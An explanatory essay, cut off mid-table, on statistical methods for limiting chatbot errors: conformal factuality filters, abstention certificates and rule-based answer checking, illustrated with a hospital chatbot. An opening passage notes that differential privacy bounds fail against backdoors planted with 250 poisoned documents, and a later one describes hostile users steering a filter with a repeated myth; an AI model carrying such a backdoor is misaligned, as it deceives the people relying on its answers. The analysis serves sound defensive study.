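Differential privacy is defined by comparing two training runs, and the definition doesn't depend on what a text means. The software can clip every gradient without checking whether the sentence behind it is true, and the proof holds for any data. Truth depends on facts outside the dataset, and no known operation on gradients limits the influence of false sentences only. Harm also depends on the user, since a drug's maximum safe dose is useful to both a careful parent and a poisoner.

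Post-processing can also make a true, harmless output false or harmful. If a chatbot correctly writes "this is not safe for children under two" and the hospital's software drops the word "not", the result is false and dangerous.

The privacy theorem gives some protection against sabotage, because it ensures that one poisoned sequence can multiply the chance of any given misbehaviour by at most 7.4, apart from *δ*. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted took 250 documents, and for that many the limit rises to at least e^500, which is too high to be useful.

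One known theorem about truth sets a minimum on errors instead of a maximum. Ramesh and colleagues summarise a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala roughly as

rate of false statements ≳ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies of the facts. If 20% of the facts appear only once and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least about 20% of the factual statements it generates will be false. A model can generate fewer false statements by putting extra probability on facts it has seen. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, privacy noise tended instead to spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

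## Conformal factuality: removing claims until an error target is met

No known training method guarantees that a model's statements are true, but a deployer can remove doubtful statements after the model writes them. Conformal factuality does this with a filter set so that a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, contains no false claims. The deployer needs only the model's answers and people to check a sample of them, so the hospital could use the method without seeing the weights or the training records.

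### Split conformal prediction

The method adapts split conformal prediction, which attaches a margin of error to any model's predictions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a treatment will lower their blood pressure. Suppose the doctor has a model that predicts the fall, and wants a range that contains the true result 90% of the time.

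1. Take 99 past patients whose results are known and whom the developer kept out of the model's training. These are the calibration set.
2. Work out how far the prediction was from the result for each patient, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th error on the list, say 6 mmHg.
4. Add it to and subtract it from each new prediction. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the range is 6 to 18.

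For *n* calibration cases and an error target *α*, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Coverage is the probability that the range contains the true result.

The doctor could widen a margin by 6 mmHg, but a sentence has no numerical margin to widen. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the answer less specific instead, which has an equivalent effect. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is more likely to be true than a claim that names a particular farm, because it allows for more possible birthplaces. The simplest way to make a long answer less specific is to delete some of its claims.

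### From a margin of error to a filter

A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim is given a risk score. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring methods, the model answers the same question five more times, and the method counts how many of the new answers repeat the claim. A filter then deletes every claim whose risk score is above a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the hospital has pharmacists check every claim in 99 answers. One of the answers, about ibuprofen for a small child, might look like this:

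| Claim | Risk score | Pharmacist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can bring down a fever | 0.05 | True |
| It comes as a liquid for young children | 0.10 | True |
| Children can safely take it with aspirin | 0.40 | False |
| It is best to take it with food | 0.55 | True |

Any threshold below 0.40 removes the false claim, along with the true one about food, so every remaining claim is true. The limit for this answer is therefore 0.40. An answer with no false claims has no limit and goes to the top of the list.

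The hospital sorts the 99 limits from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.15, as the threshold for all future answers.

The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that someone could shuffle the calibration cases and the new case together without changing their joint distribution. In that case, the new answer's limit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 limits. The filter leaves only true claims if the new limit is above the threshold, which happens when it is one of the 90 highest. Ties aside,

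P(all surviving claims are true) = 90/100 = 90%.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. The probability is at least 1 − *α* and less than 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), so with *n* = 99 answers and *α* = 10%, it is between 90% and 91%.

The proof doesn't require a good model or a good risk score. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims to meet it. The number of calibration answers limits how strict the target can be. With 99 answers, the strictest possible target is 1%, and the threshold is then the lowest limit on the list.

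Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 30% to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share from 78% to 93%. For mathematics problems, removing roughly a tenth of the claims raised it from about 75% to about 90%.

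### One calibration set can miss the target

In these tests, Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each set of 50 answers in half, chose the threshold using one half and measured factuality on the other. Factuality matched the target on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The hospital has the same problem, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets it might have drawn, and it has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of coverage once the calibration set is fixed. If the questions are independent draws from one population, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and

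standard deviation = √(*α*(1 − *α*)/(*n* + 2)) = √(0.09/101) ≈ 3 percentage points.

About 46% of calibration sets would give the hospital coverage below 90%, and about 6% would give it coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes that the usual guarantee controls only mean coverage, while the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often a bad calibration set occurs.

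A larger calibration set reduces the variation slowly. The hospital would need about 900 checked answers to bring the standard deviation down to one point. It could instead keep its 99 answers and use the 95th limit rather than the 90th. Only about 2.5% of calibration sets would then give coverage below 90%, but the filter would delete more claims.

### What an average of 90% can hide

Like any marginal guarantee, the 90% can hide a much worse result for some questions. If 80% of the hospital's questions are easy and the filter leaves only true claims in 97.5% of those answers, it can manage this in just 60% of the answers to hard questions and still meet the target:

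0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%.

A patient would prefer a conditional guarantee, which holds for their own question, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, if patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must produce prediction ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

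The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If nobody asked a question during calibration, the calibration data would look the same whether the model's answer to it was entirely true or entirely false. To guarantee 90% in both cases, the filter would have to return an empty answer at least 90% of the time. Almost every long question is new, so the filter would have to do this for almost all of them. A useful guarantee needs an assumption that connects new questions to old ones, such as that similar questions have similar error rates.

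The hospital can keep the error rate at or below 10% in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients by setting an overall error target of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 10%. But this target requires at least 199 checked answers and a very strict filter. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, no method that protects every possible group of a given size does essentially better than this crude one. The hospital can do much better if it chooses a few groups in advance, such as age bands.

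### Attempts at finer guarantees

Rubashevskii and colleagues try to adjust the threshold to each question without being told its category. They train a small neural network to predict, from the wording of the question, how strict the filter needs to be. They divide the risk scores by this prediction and then calibrate a single threshold on separate data. The marginal guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly.

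The test used 300 answers on each of eight topics, including biographies, films and landmarks, with a coverage target of 80%. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, a single threshold gave average coverage of 65% on artworks and 88% on films. With the adaptive method, coverage on all eight topics was between 78% and 81%. These results are experimental, and the method has no formal guarantee for each topic.

The adaptive filter kept an average of 4.8 claims per answer and deleted about 81% of the true ones, nearly the same as the single threshold. Both versions probably removed so much because the risk scores were weak. On a measure of how well the scores identified false claims, where 1 is perfect, the best method for Gemma got 0.24 and random scores got 0.14. A hospital using either filter would lose most of what its chatbot got right, and one answer in five could still contain an error.

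Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, offer a formal guarantee for features of the question that the deployer chooses in advance. In a simulation with 10,000 calibration prompts and ten levels of difficulty, their method stayed close to its 10% error target at every level, while a single threshold failed more often on hard prompts. A variant aims for a slightly stricter target to account for the chance that the calibration sample is unrepresentative. However, the method samples many answers and guarantees only that the selected set contains at least one correct answer, so a parent asking about a dose could receive five different doses without knowing which is right.

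For multi-step reasoning, the filter also has to consider how claims depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) accepts that claims can be treated separately when they are recalled facts, as in a biography, but not when they form an argument whose later steps rest on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) builds on a method that records these dependencies and keeps a step only if the steps it relies on are also kept. With hand-made risk scores and targets of 90% or more, that method deletes up to 60% of the true claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues train the scores to keep as many true claims as possible, which retained up to 141% more of them on 202 mathematics problems and up to 61% more on 710 problems in reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

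Filtering can also make medical advice more dangerous when a remaining claim depends on a deleted one. If the filter keeps "the usual dose is two tablets" but deletes "do not take this if you have kidney disease", the answer still counts as a success under conformal factuality because every remaining claim is true.

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most general of these methods and includes conformal factuality as a special case. The deployer defines what makes an output acceptable and how a single setting makes the system more cautious. Calibration then finds the least cautious setting at which the average acceptability of the *n* calibration cases is at least (*n* + 1)/*n* times the target. With 99 cases that each pass or fail and a 90% target, at least 90 must pass, the same number as before.

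On trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, Conf-Gen met its targets, and for most of them it needed shorter lists of candidate answers than an earlier method. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also used ClariQ, a dataset of ambiguous questions, to calibrate how many clarifying questions a chatbot should ask before it answers. This guarantees that the probability of having asked enough is at least the chosen level. A hospital could use this method to make its chatbot ask for a child's age and weight, though the dose it then recommended could still be wrong.

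### Can empty answers satisfy the guarantee?

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts towards the 90%. Suppose the filter leaves 40% of answers empty, and 90% of all answers have no false claims. Then only (90 − 40)/60 ≈ 83% of the non-empty answers have no false claims.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on systems that give the model reference documents along with the question. Across biographies, mathematics and search questions, they found that strict targets made the output much less useful because the filter left so little text. They propose reporting the share of non-empty answers, the factuality of those answers alone, and whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question.

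Defenders can reply that an answer can still be useful after claims are removed. In Mohri and Hashimoto's biographies, most answers lost about half of their claims and remained informative. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which tested systems that decide what to look up, found that stricter targets left fewer answers with any content, but the documents more often supported everything in the answers that remained. Better risk scores would also help, and they need not take much computation. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

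Another option is a looser target that limits the average share of false claims instead of requiring that there be none. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses this target when applying the method to image descriptions. An answer with one false claim in twenty then counts as 5% wrong instead of a complete failure. That may be fine for a description of a photograph, but in a medical answer the one false claim could be the dose. This target also counts an empty answer as having no errors.

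The filter only removes claims, so no threshold can add information the model left out, such as the correct dose. Removing every claim amounts to declining to answer, and some error targets can't be met without doing this at some minimum rate.

### Whose verdict counts as true?

The guarantee covers what the annotators marked as true. If the pharmacists overlook a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, the real share of error-free answers may be as low as 85%. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier work by paid crowd-workers that they labelled all the claims themselves. They also counted subjective claims as acceptable, which another team might not do.

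Language models are cheaper annotators than people. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared its labels with human judgements on 40 claims. Agreement was 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure, and most disagreements were true claims that GPT-4o had marked as false. These errors make the filter too strict, which is safer than too lenient, but 40 claims is a small sample for judging thousands of labels.

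Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before anyone labels the claims. For example, "The maximum is 4 grams a day" may be true for an adult and false for a child. Kekatos and colleagues point out that there is no agreed test for whether a statement has been correctly turned into a checkable claim, with its population, quantity and time period fixed. The language model that joins the surviving claims back into a paragraph can also change their meaning. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the paragraph so that readers can compare them.

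Mohri and Hashimoto reply that the mathematics works for any consistent definition of truth, whether it comes from experts, crowd-workers or an automatic checker. That seems right, so the hospital should publish its labelling rules with the guarantee. For example, it could promise "no claim that two pharmacists would reject", which is clearer than "no false claims".

### When new questions differ from old ones

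Exchangeability can fail without anyone noticing, such as when a flu outbreak changes what patients ask. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee did not hold under such shifts or when distracting material was added, and concluded that calibration data must closely match actual use.

Statisticians have developed partial remedies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists methods that reweight the calibration cases to match a new population, adjust the error target as results come in, or allow for a limited departure from exchangeability. Each needs additional information, such as details of how the population changed or a steady supply of newly checked answers. A hospital that has a pharmacist check a few dozen answers every week could at least notice a large drop in accuracy.

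Hostile users are harder to deal with because they can choose questions that the chatbot gets wrong. Someone who finds a myth that the chatbot repeats every time can keep asking about it. The myth passes the filter because all five repeat answers contain it, which gives it a low risk score. The average over ordinary patients may still be 90% while this user sees only errors. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a guarantee calibrated on a model answering alone can also fail when the model reads other AI systems' answers first. The hospital can reasonably limit its promise to ordinary use, but it then needs a separate defence against manipulation.

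### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that books an appointment may search, compare times, fill in a form and send a message, and it isn't obvious which of these should count as one calibration case. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. In practice errors are not independent, because a mistake in one step affects the steps after it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* concludes that better calibration of the steps does not guarantee calibration of the whole sequence, and that standard conformal methods do not directly cover sequences in which each step depends on the full history.

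Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each complete task, with all its attempts, as one case. They tested an agent on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, such as finding a research paper or reserving a hotel. The agent succeeded on about 60% of single attempts. Conf-Gen had the agent retry each task until a score passed the calibrated threshold. With fewer than two attempts on average, it guaranteed that at least one attempt would succeed in more than 65% of tasks. With more attempts, the figure rose to nearly 80%.

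A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the guarantee depends on its judgments. The user still has to pick out the successful attempt, and five attempts at booking a hotel could produce five bookings. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which plan to carry out. This would work for a hotel booking if the simulation is realistic, but a task that takes weeks and never repeats has no similar past cases to use for calibration.

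### What a deployer would have to collect

The hospital would first need a random sample of questions its own patients have asked, including badly worded ones, because questions that staff made up would not be exchangeable with real ones. The hospital must then freeze the model, instructions, claim splitter and risk score before looking at the labels, and must not use the calibration answers to improve any of them.

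Next, pharmacists have to check every claim in every answer. With 900 answers, 20 claims in each and one minute per claim, this takes 300 hours. Getting the same precision for each of five age bands would take 4,500 answers and 1,500 hours. Scoring by repetition also means generating six answers to every question, during calibration and afterwards.

The hospital should also record how many answers the filter leaves empty and how often it removes a warning, since the guarantee covers neither. With these records, it could truthfully say that on average at least 90% of its filtered answers to questions like those it sampled contain no claim its pharmacists would reject. A regulator could recalculate the threshold from the scores and labels in seconds and have its own experts recheck a sample of the labels.

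The hospital needs the provider's cooperation only to learn when the model changes. If the provider replaces the model, the pharmacists have to start again with new answers, so the contract should require notice of every change.

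## Abstention: how often a model must decline to answer to meet an error target

In conformal factuality, the error target applies to all answers, including empty ones. *Selective prediction* instead limits the error rate among the answers a system gives, and the system either returns its whole answer or abstains.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces abstention to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. If a wrong answer about a dose costs a hospital 50 times as much as sending the patient to a pharmacist, its chatbot should answer only when the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 50. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off, in which a system that declines the questions it is least certain about answers fewer questions but makes fewer errors on the rest.

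A model's error rate means little without its answer rate. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it leaves 95% of questions unanswered. The second model might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

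### The minimum abstention rate

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gets 24% of questions wrong when it answers everything, and the hospital will accept errors in at most 10% of the answers it gives. Out of 1,000 questions, 240 would get wrong answers. The hospital can do no better than to decline only questions from those 240. If it declines *d* of them, it needs

(240 − *d*) / (1,000 − *d*) ≤ 0.10, so *d* ≥ 140 / 0.9 ≈ 155.6

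The chatbot must therefore decline at least 15.6% of questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves the general version. Let *μ* be the error rate without abstention, *α* the target and *a* the share of questions declined. The answers given contribute errors on at most *α*(1 − *a*) of all questions, and the declined questions can account for at most *a*. Together they must cover all the original errors:

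*μ* ≤ *α*(1 − *a*) + *a*, so *a* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

With *μ* = 42% and *α* = 10%, the minimum abstention rate is 35.6%. In Kotte's tests of Qwen2.5 models on finding names in news articles, the error rate was 24% for the model with 72 billion weights and 42% for the one with 3 billion.

No choice of threshold, statistical bound or calibration set can get below this minimum. The hospital can therefore estimate it before building anything, by having pharmacists mark a sample of unfiltered answers. With 1,000 marked answers and a 10% target, the estimate could be about 4 percentage points too high, according to Kotte's margin for sampling error.

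### Why the real figure is higher

The minimum assumes that the system declines only questions it would have got wrong. Real systems rely on a confidence score, which also makes them decline questions they would have got right. If a share *q* of the declined answers would have been wrong, the calculation becomes

*a* = (*μ* − *α*) / (*q* − *α*)

For the chatbot with a 24% error rate and a 10% target, this gives:

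| Share of declined answers that were wrong | Questions the chatbot must decline |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6% |
| 75% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 24% | All of them |

In the last row, the score is no better than declining questions at random, which never lowers the error rate among the rest.

A model's own confidence can be nearly useless for judging whether its answer is right. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the models in Kotte's study averaged 81% confidence and were wrong 80% of the time. Kotte compared six confidence scores on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Outside data extraction, a score based on the gap in probability between the model's two most likely tokens got between 0.49 and 0.62. Counting how many of ten repeat answers matched worked better, with 0.60 to 0.82.

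*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a model repeats every time. It used semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures their spread across the groups. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, many trivia answers had an entropy of zero, including both correct answers and errors, which no entropy threshold can separate.

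Phillips and colleagues combined semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on marked examples to predict from the model's internal activations whether it will answer correctly. The combination generally helped across four models and three sets of questions, two of them medical. With one model on biomedical questions, the system could meet strict error targets using entropy scores alone only by declining nearly every question, while the combined scores brought it much closer to the targets. The main exception was the hardest medical set, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet its targets.

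A hospital can use an ordinary chat service to count how often an answer repeats. A probe needs the model's activations, so the hospital would have to run an open-weight model or get the provider to calculate the probe's score.

### How to certify a threshold

A threshold that gave 9% errors on the calibration set may give 12% in use. To certify the threshold, the deployer needs an upper confidence bound on the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes the basic method of calculating this bound for each threshold and choosing the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target.

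The simplest bound in Kotte's study uses Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* calibration answers pass the threshold and a share *r* of them are wrong, then with 90% confidence the true error rate is at most

*r* + √(ln 20 / (2*n*))

Suppose 300 answers pass and 15 are wrong. The bound is 5% + 7.1% = 12.1%, so the threshold misses a 10% target. If 1,000 answers pass and 50 are wrong, the bound is 5% + 3.9% = 8.9%, and the threshold meets the target.

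Kotte tests the strictest threshold first, then loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. This order keeps the confidence at 90% even though the procedure tests many thresholds. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

Skipping these precautions can break the guarantee. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to an earlier method that scans every threshold and picks the loosest one that meets a condition on the calibration data. Some loose thresholds look safe by luck, and searching for the loosest tends to select them. The paper's method certifies a cautious threshold on separate data, then lets the deployer loosen it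 by a limited number of places in the ranking. Its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

Kotte also used two bounds that need less data in some cases. The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when the errors vary little between answers. The other bound works like a series of bets that the error rate is below the target. The bettor starts with 1 unit and, at a 10% target, can gain at most 5% on each correct answer and lose at most 45% on each wrong one. If the true error rate is at or above 10%, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 1 in 10. Reaching 10 units therefore certifies the threshold with 90% confidence. A run of 49 correct answers is enough, compared with 150 for the Hoeffding bound.

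### Few configurations passed

Kotte tested six open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion weights on eight datasets. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and an error target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. The Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting method 80.

| Task | Average error without abstention | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
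|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into fixed fields | 3% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Finding names in text | 46% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Answering factual questions | 62% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 42% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nearly all the successes came from data extraction, where the models hardly needed to abstain. Kotte notes that these tasks followed templates, which may have made them unusually easy. At targets of 5% and 10%, no configuration from the other three tasks passed under any of the three bounds.

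With these models, the scores were usually too weak to find a large enough group of reliable answers. The bounds were not the main obstacle, since a tighter bound that Kotte examined separately raised the total only to 94. The minimum abstention rate does not rule out a certificate either, because a system with a good score could decline most questions and still be reliable on the rest.

None of the thresholds that Kotte certified missed its target on the held-out test data, and only one configuration did when Kotte repeated the split five times. Looser targets were only slightly easier to meet. At a 40% target, the best bound certified 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for factual questions. A target that loose may be good enough for sorting documents before a person reads them, but hardly for advice about medicines.

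### When the questions change

These certificates assume that new questions come from the same population as the calibration set. Kotte tested cases where they don't by choosing thresholds on one dataset, such as news articles, and using them on another, such as social media posts. The error rate among the answers exceeded the 10% target on 14 of 16 transfers. On the other two, the system met the target but declined almost every question.

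This result is weaker evidence about certificates than it seems. All 16 transfers involved finding names or answering factual questions, and in Kotte's main results no configuration for either task passed at 10% even on its own data. The transferred thresholds were therefore probably never validly certified. The models also had error rates of 40% to 84% on the new datasets, so any method would have had to decline at least a third of the inputs to meet the 10% target.

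In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of certified thresholds. They had small language models choose from lists of options, as a system that sorts customer messages might, then changed the topics, how often each option was correct, or the lists themselves. Certified thresholds exceeded a 10% error target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a score that combined several signs of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 with a score based only on the probability of the top option. A good score therefore helps, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen.

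#### Adjusting the threshold during use

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each question based on the result. It also missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes tested. According to Kotte, the method fails because it tries to keep errors at 10% of all questions, counting declined ones as error-free, instead of 10% of the questions it answers. If the system answers only half the questions, 20% of its answers can be wrong.

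The published formula suggests another reason. It sets

new threshold = old threshold + *γ*(*α* − *e*)

where *γ* is the step size and *e* is the error just observed, or zero if the system declined. The system answers when its confidence is at or above the threshold. After a wrong answer, *e* is 1, so the threshold falls and the system answers *more* questions. After a declined question it rises, and the system declines more. A rule with this sign tends to push the system towards answering everything or nothing. The results fit that pattern, since the system declined at most 10% of inputs on eight transfers and more than 90% on four. They are therefore weak evidence against online adjustment in general, though a corrected rule would still face the minimum abstention rate.

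Kotte's alternative is a monitor that keeps a running upper bound on the error rate at every threshold and lets the system answer only where the bound meets the target. It had no violations on the 16 transfers, because it declined essentially every question. On an easier stream of data-extraction tasks, it answered 65% of inputs without an error.

The monitor needs the correct answer to every question, including those the system declined, to detect when declined questions have become safe to answer. At the hospital, a pharmacist would therefore have to check every question, which is realistic in a trial period but defeats the purpose of the chatbot afterwards. The bound also covers only the questions asked so far, so a sudden change could still cause errors before the monitor reacts.

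#### Promising a minimum answer rate as well

A hospital might also need the chatbot to answer a certain share of questions, because otherwise it would have to keep its telephone line fully staffed. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guarantee both this share and the error target under *covariate shift*, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to each question stays the same. If children's doses make up 5% of the calibration questions and 20% of the new ones, the method can count each calibration answer about children four times. It needs marked answers from the old population but only unmarked questions from the new one.

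Estimating these weights takes many marked answers. In one simulated setting, a method that knew the exact weights always issued a certificate with about 16,000 marked answers, while the practical version needed about a million. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the gap is not entirely due to the weights.

Liu and colleagues then calibrated the method on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on questions about news stories. They required the system to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% errors. The method issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 trials, 1,000 for each of two models. A later check against the correct answers supported this result, since at a 10% error rate Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of the questions and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. A simpler method without safety margins indicated that Llama met the target in 99.9%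 of trials, but about 28% of the answers were wrong.

This kind of refusal is useful to a regulator because it gives the deployer a documented reason not to launch. But the weighting can't help with a new drug that isn't in the calibration set, and it gives the wrong result if the model has become worse at a familiar kind of question.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". One method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes the model on examples that pair questions beyond its knowledge with that response. Another, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

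Zhang and colleagues compared such models with ordinary ones that used an external confidence threshold. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on three sets of factual questions, setting each threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. On average, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the original model with a threshold on semantic entropy.

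TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, not from better decisions about when to decline. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and the figure for the outside threshold was almost the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and added a threshold based on a correctness probe, which lowered the error rate to 26.0% at the same answer rate. This combination made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL, so the two approaches are close.

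A trained model's answer rate is hard to adjust. In theory, a model that maximises TruthRL's reward answers whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Raising the reward for declining to +0.5 should raise this threshold to 75%, and lowering the reward to −0.5 should lower the threshold to 25%. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with these rewards, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

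Abstention training also gives no certified bound on the error rate. The hospital could still have pharmacists grade a random sample of such a model's answers and calculate a bound from the results. If the bound were 14% instead of 10%, the hospital could add an outside threshold and decline more questions, but it couldn't make the model answer questions the model had been trained to decline.

### Do better models remove the problem?

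The minimum abstention rate falls as the base error falls, and it is zero once the base error is below the target. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the error rate on trivia questions fell from 55% with 3 billion weights to 27% with 72 billion, which cut the minimum for a 10% error target from 50% to 19%. Kotte tested no frontier models. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these, so they would probably have much lower minimums on the same tasks.

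People may also set stricter targets as models improve. A chatbot with a 4% error rate could answer everything under a 10% target, but it would have to decline at least 3% of questions to meet a 1% target. Stricter targets also take more data to certify. Even if every marked answer is correct, certifying a 1% target with 90% confidence takes about 15,000 answers with the Hoeffding bound, or 230 with an exact calculation for answers that are simply right or wrong.

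The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, particularly in Llama, although a probe refitted to the new model largely compensated for this. If a stronger model makes few errors but repeats most of them with full confidence, it will have to decline many correct answers to avoid them.

### Requests without a scoreable answer

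All these calculations need a score for each output, usually 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Kotte's tasks came with reference answers, so a program could score the outputs. But a discharge letter or a reply to a worried parent has no single correct version to compare it with.

Automatic marking can fail even for short answers. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference, so "50 ml twice daily" would pass when the correct answer is "5 ml twice daily", because three of the four words match. That rule may be acceptable for questions about news stories, but a certificate based on it could not be relied on for doses.

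The hospital could ask pharmacists to mark longer answers as acceptable or not. The method would then apply to those judgements, but the base error rate would rise with length. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, about 33% of answers contain at least one error. To meet a 10% target, the chatbot would have to decline at least 26% of questions. Removing only the doubtful claims would keep more of the text. The method can't certify an error rate for a sonnet, because nobody could say what counts as an error in one.

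## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: testing answers against written rules

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right without checking it against the facts or rules that make it right. If a written policy settles the question, a deployer can check the answer against that policy. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, released Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that does this. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for AI applications, and also works with models from other companies.

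The service relies on autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into formal logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. First, language models turn a policy document into logical rules, which a person can review. Then, each time the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

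### From a staff handbook to a verdict

Suppose the hospital runs a second chatbot for its employees, and its handbook grants parental leave to full-time staff who have worked there for more than 12 months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses this policy as an example. The first stage produces three variables (whether the employee is full-time, the number of months worked and whether the employee is eligible) and one rule:

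(full-time and months > 12) → eligible

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". Someone from the personnel department can read the rule in structured English, see which handbook sentence it came from and correct the rule.

Reviewing a long document takes much more work. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At five minutes per rule, checking the rules alone would take about 120 hours. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting small, because ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones.

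In the second stage, an employee writes that they are full-time and have been there for 18 months, and asks if they can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. The translation has two premises, full-time = true and months = 18, and one claim, eligible = true. The solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. It looks for a case where the rule and the premises hold but the claim is false. The rule excludes every such case, so the verdict is Valid. If the chatbot had said no, the solver would have found no case where the claim was true, and the verdict would have been Invalid.

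The rule says nothing about an employee with three months of service. The solver can find one case in which that employee is eligible and another in which they aren't, so either answer gets the verdict Satisfiable. The handbook's authors presumably meant that *only* staff with more than 12 months qualify, which takes a second rule:

eligible → (full-time and months > 12)

| Employee | Chatbot's answer | First rule only | Both rules |
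|---|---|---|---|
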